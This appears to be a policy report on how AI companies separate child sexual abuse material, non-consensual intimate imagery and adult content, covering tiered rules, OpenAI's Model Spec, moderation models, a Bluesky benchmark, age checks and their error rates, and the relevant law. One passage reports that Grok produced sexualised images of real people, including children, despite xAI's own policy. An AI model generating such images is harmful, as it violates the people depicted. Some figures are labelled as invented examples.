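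The companies' commitment on this point covers image, video and audio data but not text. A language model needs training text about both children and sex to explain puberty, summarise a court judgment or help a teacher recognise signs of abuse. Novels and newspapers discuss the two subjects side by side, so removing either one would damage a language model's lawful uses far more than leaving out pornography damages an image model's.

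Generated images and written fiction can also cause different kinds of harm. A generated photograph can show a real child's face, and investigators may spend days looking for a victim who does not exist. A story about an invented child does neither, but it may still sexualise children, and OpenAI bans users who try to get such stories from its models. Age is easier to check in written fiction because the author can state it, while a person invented by an image generator has no actual age to check. A text service can therefore allow love scenes between adults and refuse sexual scenes with minors, often using evidence in the text itself. It still has to check for characters whom the text calls adults but describes as children.

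## Policies that separate banned content from adult-only content

Once a company can tell CSAM, NCII and consensual adult material apart, it has to decide what to do with each. A tiered policy has a prohibited tier, closed to every user, and an age-gated tier, open to adults. To place a request in one of them, a moderator or a model can ask four questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the request sexualise anyone under 18, real or invented? If it does, refuse, whoever is asking and whatever the reason.
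2. Does it sexualise a real, identifiable person who has not agreed to it? If it does, refuse.
3. Does the law where the user lives forbid the material? If it does, refuse there and tell the user why.
4. Is the user an adult, and does the material suit the product? If both are true, allow it. If not, refuse or offer a milder version.

The order of the four checks matters because the service records the first failure as its reason for refusing and acts on that reason. The order doesn't change which requests the service grants, since a request has to pass all four. Suppose a boy asks an image generator to undress a fifteen-year-old classmate. The request sexualises a minor and also lacks her consent. If the service checked consent first, it would record NCII, and its staff might never consider whether they have to report the case to NCMEC. Checking the user's age last also means that the service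 can refuse content banned for everyone without an age check.

Here are four requests, with the point at which each one stops.

| Request | Sexualises a minor? | Real person without consent? | Unlawful locally? | Audience and setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verified adult wants a sexual story about two invented fifteen-year-olds | Yes | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Refuse everyone |
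| A user uploads a photograph of a colleague and wants a nude version | No | Yes | Not asked | Not asked | Refuse everyone |
| An adult in Indonesia wants an explicit picture of two invented adults | No | No | Yes | Not asked | Refuse in Indonesia and explain |
| A user of a fiction-writing app wants a love scene between two adult characters | No | No | No | Suitable for adults | Write it for an adult; offer a teenager a version without explicit detail |

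The company can refuse the story about the fifteen-year-olds without deciding whether an American court would find it obscene. It can also refuse to undress the colleague in a picture, although US federal law punishes only publishing the result. The love scene would not be allowed in a bank's customer-service bot, even for an adult, because it doesn't suit the product.

A service often doesn't know whether a person has consented or how old a character is, so the outcome depends on what it assumes by default. When a request sexualises a real person, the sensible default is to assume they haven't consented, because a wrong acceptance does far more harm than a wrong refusal. Assuming that invented characters of unstated age are minors would not work, because novelists rarely give ages and the service would refuse most love scenes. It has to judge age from the rest of the text instead, for instance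 from whether the characters have jobs or homework.

The legal question is the hardest to turn into a rule. *Adult Content Prohibitions* (2022), an article on American law, treats the lists of forbidden acts that circulate in the adult industry as urban legends, because material showing consenting adults is illegal only if it is obscene. An American company that bans particular acts between adults is therefore usually applying its own rule or a payment company's, and should not tell users that the law requires the ban.

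### The tiers in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, is the most complete published policy of this kind. The 27 October 2025 version divides disallowed content into prohibited, restricted and sensitive content.

Only sexual content involving minors counts as prohibited. The ban covers fictional minors as well as real ones, and it extends to transformations, so a model should refuse to translate or summarise such a text even when the user supplies it. A model must not endorse or justify the material, or suggest other ways to get it. If a user asks for a sexual story about a high-school pupil and a teacher, the model should decline and may offer a story about the psychological and legal consequences, without sexual detail.

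An exception allows non-graphic discussion in education and in accounts of personal harm, so it covers a child's report of abuse. In these cases the model should keep a factual tone. The Aegis label for minors has no such exception.

Restricted content includes dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data. Erotica and gore are sensitive content, which models may produce in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. If a user asks for an explicit story about two people on a train, the model should write a suggestive one that leaves out the explicit parts. It should simply answer a question about what happens in the body during intercourse.

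OpenAI also gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a rule at the highest level, Root, not even OpenAI through a system message, which is an instruction it can insert into a conversation. OpenAI can use system messages to change rules at the next level, System, but developers and users can't change them. OpenAI gives the user's age as an example of why System rules might need to vary. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a Root rule and the limit on erotica is a System rule, so OpenAI could allow erotica for adults by changing the system message in their conversations, without affecting the ban.

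A developer who runs an adult fiction site can't make that change alone. The Model Spec is stricter here than AILuminate, which lets each evaluator decide whether to count sexual content.

OpenAI distinguished the three kinds of content before it gave their rules different levels of authority. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, says the February 2025 version broke with an earlier position that prohibited all sexual content. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of that version, lists both the ban on sexualising minors and the limit on erotica among its "Platform" rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Platform and System rules had equal authority until 12 September 2025, when OpenAI renamed the Platform level "Root" and placed it above System.

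The same notes list no change to the rules on adult sexual content in the updates of 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, though both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe. The December update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which models refuse sexualised role-play.

The Model Spec is not a reliable guide to what ChatGPT will write. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI usually aims for behaviour up to three months ahead, and that its production models do not yet fully comply. The document is more useful for complaints. If ChatGPT refuses to explain contraception, a user can cite the rule to show that the refusal is an error and not OpenAI's policy.

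### Where the Model Spec leaves NCII

NCII does not appear among the prohibited content. The closest rule is a single sentence that restricts erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities, and extreme gore, with the same exceptions for all three. The February 2025 version already grouped erotica with illegal and non-consensual acts.

Grouping this material together causes few problems while a product refuses all of it. It becomes a problem when OpenAI lifts the restriction for adults, because a system message that only switched the rule off would also allow depictions of illegal acts outside the permitted contexts. The message would have to restate which parts of the rule still apply.

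The phrase "non-consensual sexual activities" is also a poor test for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because it refers to the acts depicted, while NCII depends on whether a real person agreed to the image. The phrase therefore excludes a synthetic image of a colleague having consensual sex but covers a serious novel about rape, even though the novel's characters are invented and nobody was hurt in writing it. The restriction on erotica currently covers the image of the colleague, but an adult mode would lift that restriction.

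OpenAI does promise a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The promise is in a note of commentary, however, and by the document's own conventions commentary doesn't instruct the model. Several other rules might fill the gap:

- The privacy rule, at Root level, tells models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people. Its examples concern phone numbers, home addresses and the like, and it may miss synthetic nudes for the same reason as Llama Guard's "Privacy" category.
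- The rule against helping with illicit behaviour, also at Root level, applies when a user indicates an unlawful purpose. It is of less use when the request gives no purpose at all.
- The rule on complying with local law gives different answers in different places, because EU and American law treat synthetic nudes differently.

Under one Root rule, however, models should translate, summarise, format or correct restricted and sensitive material that a user supplies, and should assume that the user has the right to supply it. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the content gains little from having it reworked. That is convincing for a dangerous recipe, which the user could follow anyway, but less so for a former partner's intimate messages, where the harm comes from other people reading them. The model still may not add disallowed material of its own, so it may not undress a person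 in a photograph. OpenAI adds that it can act outside the model, for example when somebody reports unauthorised content.

OpenAI's usage policies, which tell people what they may use its services for, are clearer. The late October 2025 revision explicitly forbids non-consensual intimate content. OpenAI can close the account of someone who breaks that rule, but the victim would be better off if the model had refused the request. A Root rule against sexualising a real person without consent would require the model to refuse, and would still apply if OpenAI allowed erotica for adults.

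### How other companies draw the line

Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI separates the three kinds of material. It lists child sexual abuse and NCII as separate items under dangerous or illegal activities, and puts pornography under another heading. It bans all three, with possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy also bans sexually explicit content, including erotic chat, for all users, and covers child safety in a separate section. Neither policy has an age-gated tier for erotica, but both companies could still record and handle a request for CSAM differently from a request for a love scene.

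xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 was closer to the tiered design. It banned the sexualisation of children and pornographic depictions of a person's likeness, with no general ban on erotica about invented adults. The rule on likenesses was in force when Grok undressed photographs of real people around the start of 2026. The wording was better than the Model Spec's on this point and it made no difference to the victims, because xAI had not made the product follow it.

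Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models, which other companies run, bans child sexual exploitation and failure to apply legally required age checks. It has no general ban on erotica, so Meta leaves decisions about adult-only content to whoever builds the product. This is reasonable for downloadable models because only the product's operator deals directly with users.

Meta knows more about the audience on Facebook and Instagram and writes more detailed rules. Its *Adult Sexual Solicitation and Sexually Explicit Language* policy limits several kinds of content to adults, including discussion of sexual practices, links to adult subscription sites, and explicit language in jokes or satire. Meta's ban on child sexual exploitation covers art, AI-generated content, fictional characters and dolls as well as photographs.

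Even a detailed policy on adult imagery can group very different material together. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* lists fetish imagery that includes acts likely to kill someone, cannibalism, bestiality, incest and BDSM. BDSM counts only when sexual indicators are also present, so Meta evidently thought about the difference. But a picture that two adults made of their own consensual bondage is still on the same list as a depiction of a lethal act.

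Under YouTube's *Nudity and sexual content policies*, whether a video is allowed depends partly on context. A documentary on breast cancer is acceptable, but clips from it might not be if somebody posts them out of context. YouTube may also restrict a video to viewers above a certain age if it contains sexual content but doesn't break the rules.

Both platforms ban pornography, so their adult-only tiers contain fairly mild material. An adult site would put nearly its whole catalogue in its adult-only tier. The tiered design doesn't require a company to host pornography. A company that refuses to host it can attribute that decision to the kind of product it runs, without accusing anyone of abuse.

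### Switching off one category

A service with an age-gated tier needs a filter that applies different rules to different users. A guard model such as Llama Guard makes this fairly simple in theory, because the operator lists the categories in the prompt. The operator includes every sexual category for users of unknown age, but for verified adults leaves out "Sexual Content" and keeps "Child Sexual Exploitation" and "Sex-Related Crimes".

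This works only if the model puts the worst material in the right category. Suppose an operator tests a guard model on 100 texts that sexualise children. With every category on, the model flags 98, 80 as child exploitation and 18 only as sexual content. The 98% recall makes the filter look good, but recall may fall to 80% when the operator switches off "Sexual Content" for adults. Some of the 18 might then move into the child category, but the operator can't know that without repeating the test with "Sexual Content" off.

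The figures are invented, but the mistake is easy to make when a benchmark scores only whether a guard model labeled a text unsafe. An operator who plans to switch a category off should measure the model's performance on the remaining categories alone before any adult user uses the new setting.

Because Llama Guard has no label for non-consensual intimate imagery, an image service that switched off "Sexual Content" would also have to add its own category for sexualised images of real people and keep it on for everyone. The evidence on whether a guard model will follow a definition that was not in its training is discouraging.

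### Models that read the policy

Most classifiers are trained on examples that people have labelled according to a policy, not on the policy itself. If the company changes the policy, it has to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an alternative, a model that anyone can download in two sizes. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a judgement with its reasoning. An operator could write the four questions above as a policy, keep one version for verified adults and another for everyone else, and edit a sentence when a country changes its law. A reviewer can also read the reasoning, which may show, for example, that the model mistook a character who is a pupil for a teacher.

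OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. A model that gets each of four policies right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 81% of the time. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard did better on this test than gpt-5-thinking, one of its general-purpose models. On ToxicChat, a public benchmark of questions that people put to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and none of the published comparisons isolates sexual content.

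OpenAI says that a model that reads a policy can still be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it takes a lot of time and computing power. The lower accuracy matters less for rare material such as Aegis's "Sexual Minor" category, and OpenAI recommends the new method where developers lack examples. But a shortage of examples also makes it hard to check whether the model applies the policy correctly.

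OpenAI limits the computing power needed by checking content in two stages. For biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier first picks out any content that might be on the topic. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard, then judges that content against the policy. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the company's total computing power.

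A merged "sexual" label would have a legitimate use in the same arrangement. The broad label could select content for closer review, and the policy-reading model could sort that content into CSAM, NCII and adult material, provided that nothing is blocked, banned or reported based on the broad label alone. The weakness is that material the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the broad classifier finds 99% of the sexual material involving minors and the policy-reading model recognises 90% of that, together they find about 89%.

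The downloadable model derives from the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI says handle only text, so an image service would still need hash matching and image classifiers for child protection. Safety Reasoner does check images and video, and it can block unsafe output from OpenAI's image generator or its Sora 2 video model during generation.

### Rules or examples on Bluesky

A company can explain a policy to a model by stating the rules or showing it past decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky.

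Bluesky is a good place to test the adult-only tier because it permits adult content and labels it so that viewers can hide it. Its four labels are "porn" for explicit content, "sexual" for suggestive content, "figurative" for drawings and similar work, and "nudity". Classifiers from Hive apply them automatically.

The researchers collected 1,000 random posts, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled, 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and 1,000 from verified organisations such as newspapers and universities. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled disagreements. They then gave general-purpose models various combinations of the label definitions, the reasons behind the policy, and detailed rules with exceptions. The detailed rules came from Hive because Bluesky doesn't publish the ones its human moderators follow.

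The table shows the results on the random posts when the models had the complete policy. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
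| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts in this sample, but it missed nearly nine in ten of the posts that the researchers considered harmful. Gemini found two thirds of them, but almost half of its flags were wrong. Those errors are tolerable if Bluesky only covers a flagged post with a warning that adults can click away, but not if it bans the person who posted it. Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so the gap between Gemini and the two open models, Gemma and Qwen, may reflect only a few posts.

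Detailed rules helped more than anything else the researchers added. Models given only the labels' names and definitions flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. This is a problem for taxonomies with one-sentence definitions, because they lack the exceptions that kept the models from flagging harmless posts. Bluesky's complete policy is about 3,000 words long and Meta's is more than eight times that, so the result may not carry over to Meta's.

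Showing the models past decisions worked almost as well as giving them rules. Gemini reached an F1 of 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with rules. But the examples made the open models more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost and time for the commercial ones. Rules are also easier to publish and dispute than past decisions, so a company has little reason to prefer examples unless it can't put its policy into words.

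Llama Guard did badly on the random posts, with an F1 of 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. Giving it the full policy did not close the gap. Social-media posts with pictures are a fair test of whether Llama Guard can follow an operator's new definitions, as it would need to if an operator added a category for NCII. They don't fairly test its usual job, because Meta designed it to check conversations with chatbots.

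The better models are expensive to run on every post. Gemini cost up to $49 for the 4,000 posts, a little over one cent each. Majumdar and colleagues counted 1.14 billion posts on Bluesky between March and December 2025. Checking all of them at that price would have cost about $14 million. Gemma, which a company can run on its own machines, handled about 49 posts with images a minute with the full policy. Bluesky would have needed more than fifty copies to keep up.

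The main scores don't reflect which label a model assigned. When Gemma and Qwen disagreed about adult content, Gemma often labelled it "sexual" or "figurative" where Qwen labelled it "porn". A service that shows suggestive drawings to teenagers but reserves pornography for adults would show teenagers different material depending on which of the two models it used.

The study also provides little evidence about the prohibited tier, because none of Bluesky's nine main labels is for CSAM or NCII. It tested how well models sort material that adults may see, but not how reliably they would apply a written rule about a minor or a person who never consented.

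## How age checks work and how often they fail

An age-gated tier protects minors only as well as its age check works. A minor who passes as an adult gets explicit material that the service would otherwise have toned down, and an adult who fails the check loses access to material the policy allows. Both errors can happen even if the content filters work perfectly.

An age check also cannot show whether the material is lawful or whether the people shown agreed to it. OpenAI faced a problem that even perfect age checks would not have solved while preparing an adult mode for ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, the company was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of non-consensual behaviour or child sexual abuse.

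### Five kinds of check

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth that the user types, or a ticked box | The age the user claims | The service |
| Age prediction | Account history, hours of use, topics of conversation | An estimate of whether the user is under 18 | The service, which had most of it already |
| Facial estimation | A live selfie or short video | An estimated age, or a pass or fail | Usually an outside company, though some versions run on the user's own device |
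| Identity document | A passport, licence or identity card, often with a selfie to match | A date of birth | Usually an outside company |
| Reusable age token | One of the stronger checks above, done once | A signed statement that the holder is over 18 | The issuer may keep the evidence; the site sees only the statement |

Self-declaration costs almost nothing, but it stops only children who tell the truth. Age prediction is harder to mislead with a single false answer because it draws on weeks of behaviour. The industry already called this "age inference", and Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* treats OpenAI's term, "age prediction", as another example of companies renaming something that a new international standard is meant to define.

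An identity document is the most exact proof of age, provided it is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. With a token, users don't have to repeat the check for every site. They prove their age once to an issuer, which puts a digitally signed statement on their phone. When a site requests proof of age, the phone sends the statement and the site checks the signature. A well-designed token contains no name or birth date, and the issuer does not learn which site requested it. But a token shows only that an adult obtained it, so the system also needs a way to confirm that the same person is using the phone. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A*, the main report of an Australian government trial, describes a One Click Group product that does this with facial recognition and stores no data on a server.

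The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* calls age checks "practical and achievable", based on a trial of more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group that reviewed the trial, quotes the caveat that most age-estimation products were highly accurate outside "buffer zones" around the age limit. For an over-18 service, the buffer zone includes sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, who are probably the minors most eager to get in.

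### Why a seventeen-year-old is hard to recognise

The most useful independent figures on facial age estimation come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which tests developers' software on photographs of people whose ages it knows. The photographs come from visa applications, police mugshots, immigration interviews and border crossings.

In 2014 NIST found that the most accurate age-estimation program missed a person's age by 4.3 years on average. By 2024 the average error in a test scenario for children's online safety ranged from about 2.5 years for the best of six programs to 5.2 for the worst, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Even with an average error of 2.5 years, a service that accepted everyone estimated to be 18 or older would let in many seventeen-year-olds.

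Services set the threshold above the legal age to allow for errors in the software's estimates. Under "Challenge 25", a rule borrowed from shops that sell alcohol, the software accepts only people it estimates to be at least 25 and sends everyone else to another check, such as a document. A seventeen-year-old gets through only if the software overestimates their age by eight years. Most adults between 18 and 24 have to go through the second check, as do some older adults who look young.

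The false positive rate in this test is the share of under-age people whom the software estimates to be 25 or older. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate in the May 2026 results was 1.7%, give or take 1.0 percentage points, for software from the German company Dermalog. In the first round, in 2024, rates on immigration-interview photographs ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%.

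The quality of the picture matters nearly as much as the choice of program. The lowest rate in 2024 was 0.047 on immigration-interview photographs, which have uniform backgrounds, but 0.130 on border photographs, which an officer takes with a webcam, often at an angle and in poor light. A selfie taken in a teenager's bedroom is probably closer to a border photograph. A company that quotes the best published rate as its own is probably understating how often its checks fail, unless it uses that program on pictures of that quality.

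NIST also breaks errors down by sex and region of birth, and Biometric Update reports that the gaps between groups are shrinking in the newest software. The test uses stored photographs, so it does not measure how well a product detects someone trying to fool the camera.

### OpenAI's system

OpenAI set out its priorities in September 2025. In OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*, the company put teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom where they conflict. It began rolling the system out in January 2026, and an account now goes through up to four steps:

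1. The user gives an age at sign-up. Anyone who enters an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teen experience.
2. For other accounts, a model estimates whether the user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age, the usual hours of activity, patterns of use over time and the stated age among its signals. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the current help page, adds the general topics a user talks about.
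3. If the model thinks the user may be a minor, ChatGPT applies the teen protections. If it lacks confidence or information, it defaults to "a safer experience". The estimate can change later, so an account can move from the adult experience to the teen one.
4. An adult in the wrong group can verify her age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Once she has done so, OpenAI stops predicting her age.

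Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of verification. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but no image. An adult who prefers not to verify their age can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on.

OpenAI's under-18 principles of December 2025 govern what happens after the age check. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) bases them on four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to set clear expectations. OpenAI showed a draft to the American Psychological Association.

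On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a fuller version of ChatGPT for teenagers, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It restricts explicit sexual and graphic content. The revised principles ban sexual role-play with teenagers, and ChatGPT should also not use romantic language with them or suggest that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

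### The first outside test

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports the first large outside test. The group, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, mainly because parental alerts were missing, crisis referrals were weak and the chatbot still sounded like a friend.

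In tests, ChatGPT refused every request for overtly romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the teen experience launched. It was less reliable at detecting romance expressed without the usual vocabulary. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as the tester's partner.

The age check did much worse. Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19, then behaved like young teenagers for seven days, in more than 160 chats and about 1,000 prompts. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and some said outright that they were 13. OpenAI's system never reclassified any of the accounts as a teenager's. Fowler (2026), who works with the testing team, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that ChatGPT replied with remarks about what people are like "at 13". The chat model was using the stated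 age in its answers, while the separate system that sorts accounts still classed the user as an adult.

OpenAI told Axios that the system deliberately waits for several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and can take up to two weeks. The company also said that users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*).

The test lasted seven days and the system can take fourteen, so the test cannot show that the system never works. The testers were also adults posing as children on a handful of American accounts, and they may have behaved differently from real children in ways the model detects. Still, OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would default to the under-18 experience when it lacked confidence about someone's age, and it acknowledged in October 2026 that users whose age it has yet to determine get weaker protections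 than that.

For an adult tier, how a service treats accounts whose age group is still undecided could matter more than the final error rate. If it opened erotica to every account it had not yet flagged, a minor who gave a false age could have access for up to two weeks. If it first required a confident estimate or a verified age, adults would have to wait. Users who are not logged in are even harder to assess because they have no account history. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists detection of these users among the things OpenAI has yet to explain.

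### The 12% figure and the opposite error

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at times classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. Both The Decoder and Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, repeat the figure. The Decoder adds that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. Multiplying the two gives

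100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000 minors a week.

The 12 million would be largely the same people from week to week, and not all of them would ask for erotica. The 100 million must also be an estimate, since many children give a false age. The error rate was reported as that high "at times", so it may have improved since. Futurism's *Details emerge about OpenAI's adult mode* includes OpenAI's reply to the Journal that it still believed in treating adults like adults but that "getting the experience right will take more time". The reply explains the postponed launch but gives no newer error rate.

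Age checks also misclassify adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen experience, but complaints don't show how often this happens. Common Sense Media puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over a billion in September 2026. Subtracting the 100 million minors leaves roughly 900 million adults. If 5% of those adults were misclassified, the teen experience would contain 45 million adults and 88 million minors, so about one person in three there would be an adult. Because adults so heavily outnumber minors, this 5% error rate would affect more people than the 12% error rate among minors.

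OpenAI puts an account into the teen experience when the estimated chance that the user is under 18 reaches a cut-off. It could reduce either error by moving that cut-off. The 12% in the table comes from the reporting, and the other rates are invented.

| Cut-off | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20%, or 20 million | 2%, or 18 million |
| Middle | 12%, or 12 million | 5%, or 45 million |
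| Strict | 4%, or 4 million | 15%, or 135 million |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one protects 8 million more minors and restricts 90 million more adults. The strict setting is therefore better than the middle one if letting one minor through is more than about 11 times (90 / 8) as bad as restricting one adult. By the same method, the lenient setting is best if letting one minor through is less than about 3.4 times (27 / 8) as bad. Outsiders can work out roughly how a company has weighed the two groups if it publishes its error rates, but not if it says only that it errs on the side of caution.

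A second check can reduce the number of minors who get through without moving the cut-off. Suppose the adult tier also required a selfie, and the selfie software was as good as the best program in NIST's May 2026 results. If all 12 million misclassified minors tried it, about 204,000 would pass. This assumes that the two checks fail independently, which is optimistic, because a seventeen-year-old with adult habits may well look like an adult too. It also matters whether the selfie can overrule the prediction, as a successful verification does in OpenAI's current system. If a selfie alone could open an adult tier, and all 100 million minors tried, about 1.7 million would pass. Requiring both checks would mean that every adult who wanted a love scene had to submit a selfie.

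### What American and British law require

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with a government identity document or certain transaction records.

The dispute was mainly about how strictly courts should examine such a law. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for a law that restricts speech because of its content, the state has to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Under rational-basis review, almost any reasonable law survives. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks, but the appeals court applied rational-basis review and allowed them. The Supreme Court voted six to three for intermediate scrutiny, which requires that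 the law serve an important state interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned for the majority that a state's power to keep such material from minors, which goes back to *Ginsberg*, includes the ordinary means of enforcing it. He concluded that asking for proof of age burdens adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that strict scrutiny should apply because the law directly burdens speech that adults have a right to see, and does so because of its content. She thought Texas might win even under that test. Under the majority's ruling, the state did not have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as filters on children's devices, would not work.

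Since 25 July 2025, Britain has required services that allow pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. Ofcom, the regulator, judges a method by its technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. It says facial age estimation, photo-ID matching and credit-card checks can qualify, but it rules out self-declaration. It has set no maximum error rate, so it is unclear from the guidance alone whether a system that missed 12% of minors would pass.

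The duty changed behaviour. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, said in October 2025 that the site's UK traffic had fallen by 77% since July. Ofcom said visits to pornographic sites overall had fallen by almost a third. The gap between the two figures fits Aylo's complaint that users had moved to sites that ignore the law, although Aylo has a commercial reason to make it. Use of virtual private networks, which make a visitor appear to be in another country, also jumped in July, so some of the visitors missing from the UK figures were probably still using the sites. These figures don't measure how many children see pornography, which the duty is meant to reduce.

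These laws mostly don't cover written erotica. Britain's Online Safety Act excludes text-only material from its pornography duties. Texas's definition includes "descriptions" of sexual displays, which might cover prose, but a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to reach the law's one-third threshold for sexual material. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images for users they know to be minors. It also forbids directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, but doesn't generally prohibit written sex scenes. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI planned to limit explicit material in that mode to text. These three laws would therefore have left its age gate largely to company policy.

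### Privacy and free speech

The most obvious privacy objection is that someone has to store the evidence, and it can be exposed. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents might have been exposed in an attack on a customer-service vendor, which had been using them to review appeals about users' ages. The people at risk therefore included adults whom an age check had misjudged, the same group that OpenAI sends to Persona.

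Prompt deletion reduces the damage. If the 45 million misplaced adults in the example above verified their ages at an even rate over a year, a company that kept everything would end the year with selfies or documents from 45 million people. A company that deleted them after seven days would hold data from about 860,000 people at any one time. That is still a tempting target, and users have to trust that deletion happens. Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* reports that the Australian trial found grounds for suspicion, because some vendors were building tools that would let police or regulators retrace how a person had proved their age.

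Age prediction spares most people from showing documents, but it analyses what they talk about and when. OpenAI's help page says users who dislike this can verify with Persona instead, if that option is available to them, though this also means disclosing personal information. TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca* reports that some users also suspect OpenAI of preparing for compulsory identification, or fear that it will train models on what they submit, which the company denies. In theory, tokens resolve most of the privacy objection, because the site learns only that the user is over 18, but they require an issuer that users trust and sites that accept its tokens.

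The free-speech objection to age checks remains even if no data leaks, because some adults have no valid document and others will give up lawful reading rather than link their name or face to it. That fear is strongest when the material reveals something about the reader, such as being gay in a family that would not accept it. Defenders answer that shops have asked for proof of age for decades. That comparison works better for a token than for an uploaded passport, because a shop assistant glances at a card and hands it back, while an online check can leave a record.

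An adult who fails an age check loses more on some services than on others. A pornographic site shuts her out entirely. ChatGPT's teen experience removes sexual and romantic role-play and some violent material, but she can still ask about most things, and Common Sense Media found its advice on puberty and coming out generally suitable for teenagers. A stricter cut-off is therefore easier to justify for a chatbot than for a pornographic site, as long as the chatbot's teen version keeps answering such questions.

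## How AI developers handled adult content from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both decided to permit adult content but took opposite approaches. OpenAI announced erotica for adults in ChatGPT and planned to put it behind an age check, but had not released it by September 2026. xAI released a setting for sexual content in its image and video generator in 2025. It added safeguards under pressure after its chatbot, Grok, posted sexualised pictures of real people, including children, on the social network X.

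### From a line in a draft to an indefinite hold

In the first draft of the Model Spec, published on 8 May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether it could "responsibly provide the ability to generate NSFW content in age-appropriate contexts". NSFW, short for "not safe for work", covered erotica, extreme gore, slurs and profanity. OpenAI's rules at the time banned most sexually explicit and suggestive material, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024). Some commentators read the statement as a plan for AI pornography. A spokesperson told Quartz that OpenAI had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography" and considered deepfakes unacceptable.

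In February 2025, OpenAI relaxed its rules to let its models write erotica and gore without a warning in suitable contexts, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'* reports. The change helped novelists more than people who wanted erotica for its own sake. For the second group, OpenAI promised only to keep exploring a "grown-up mode", which it said many users and developers had asked for.

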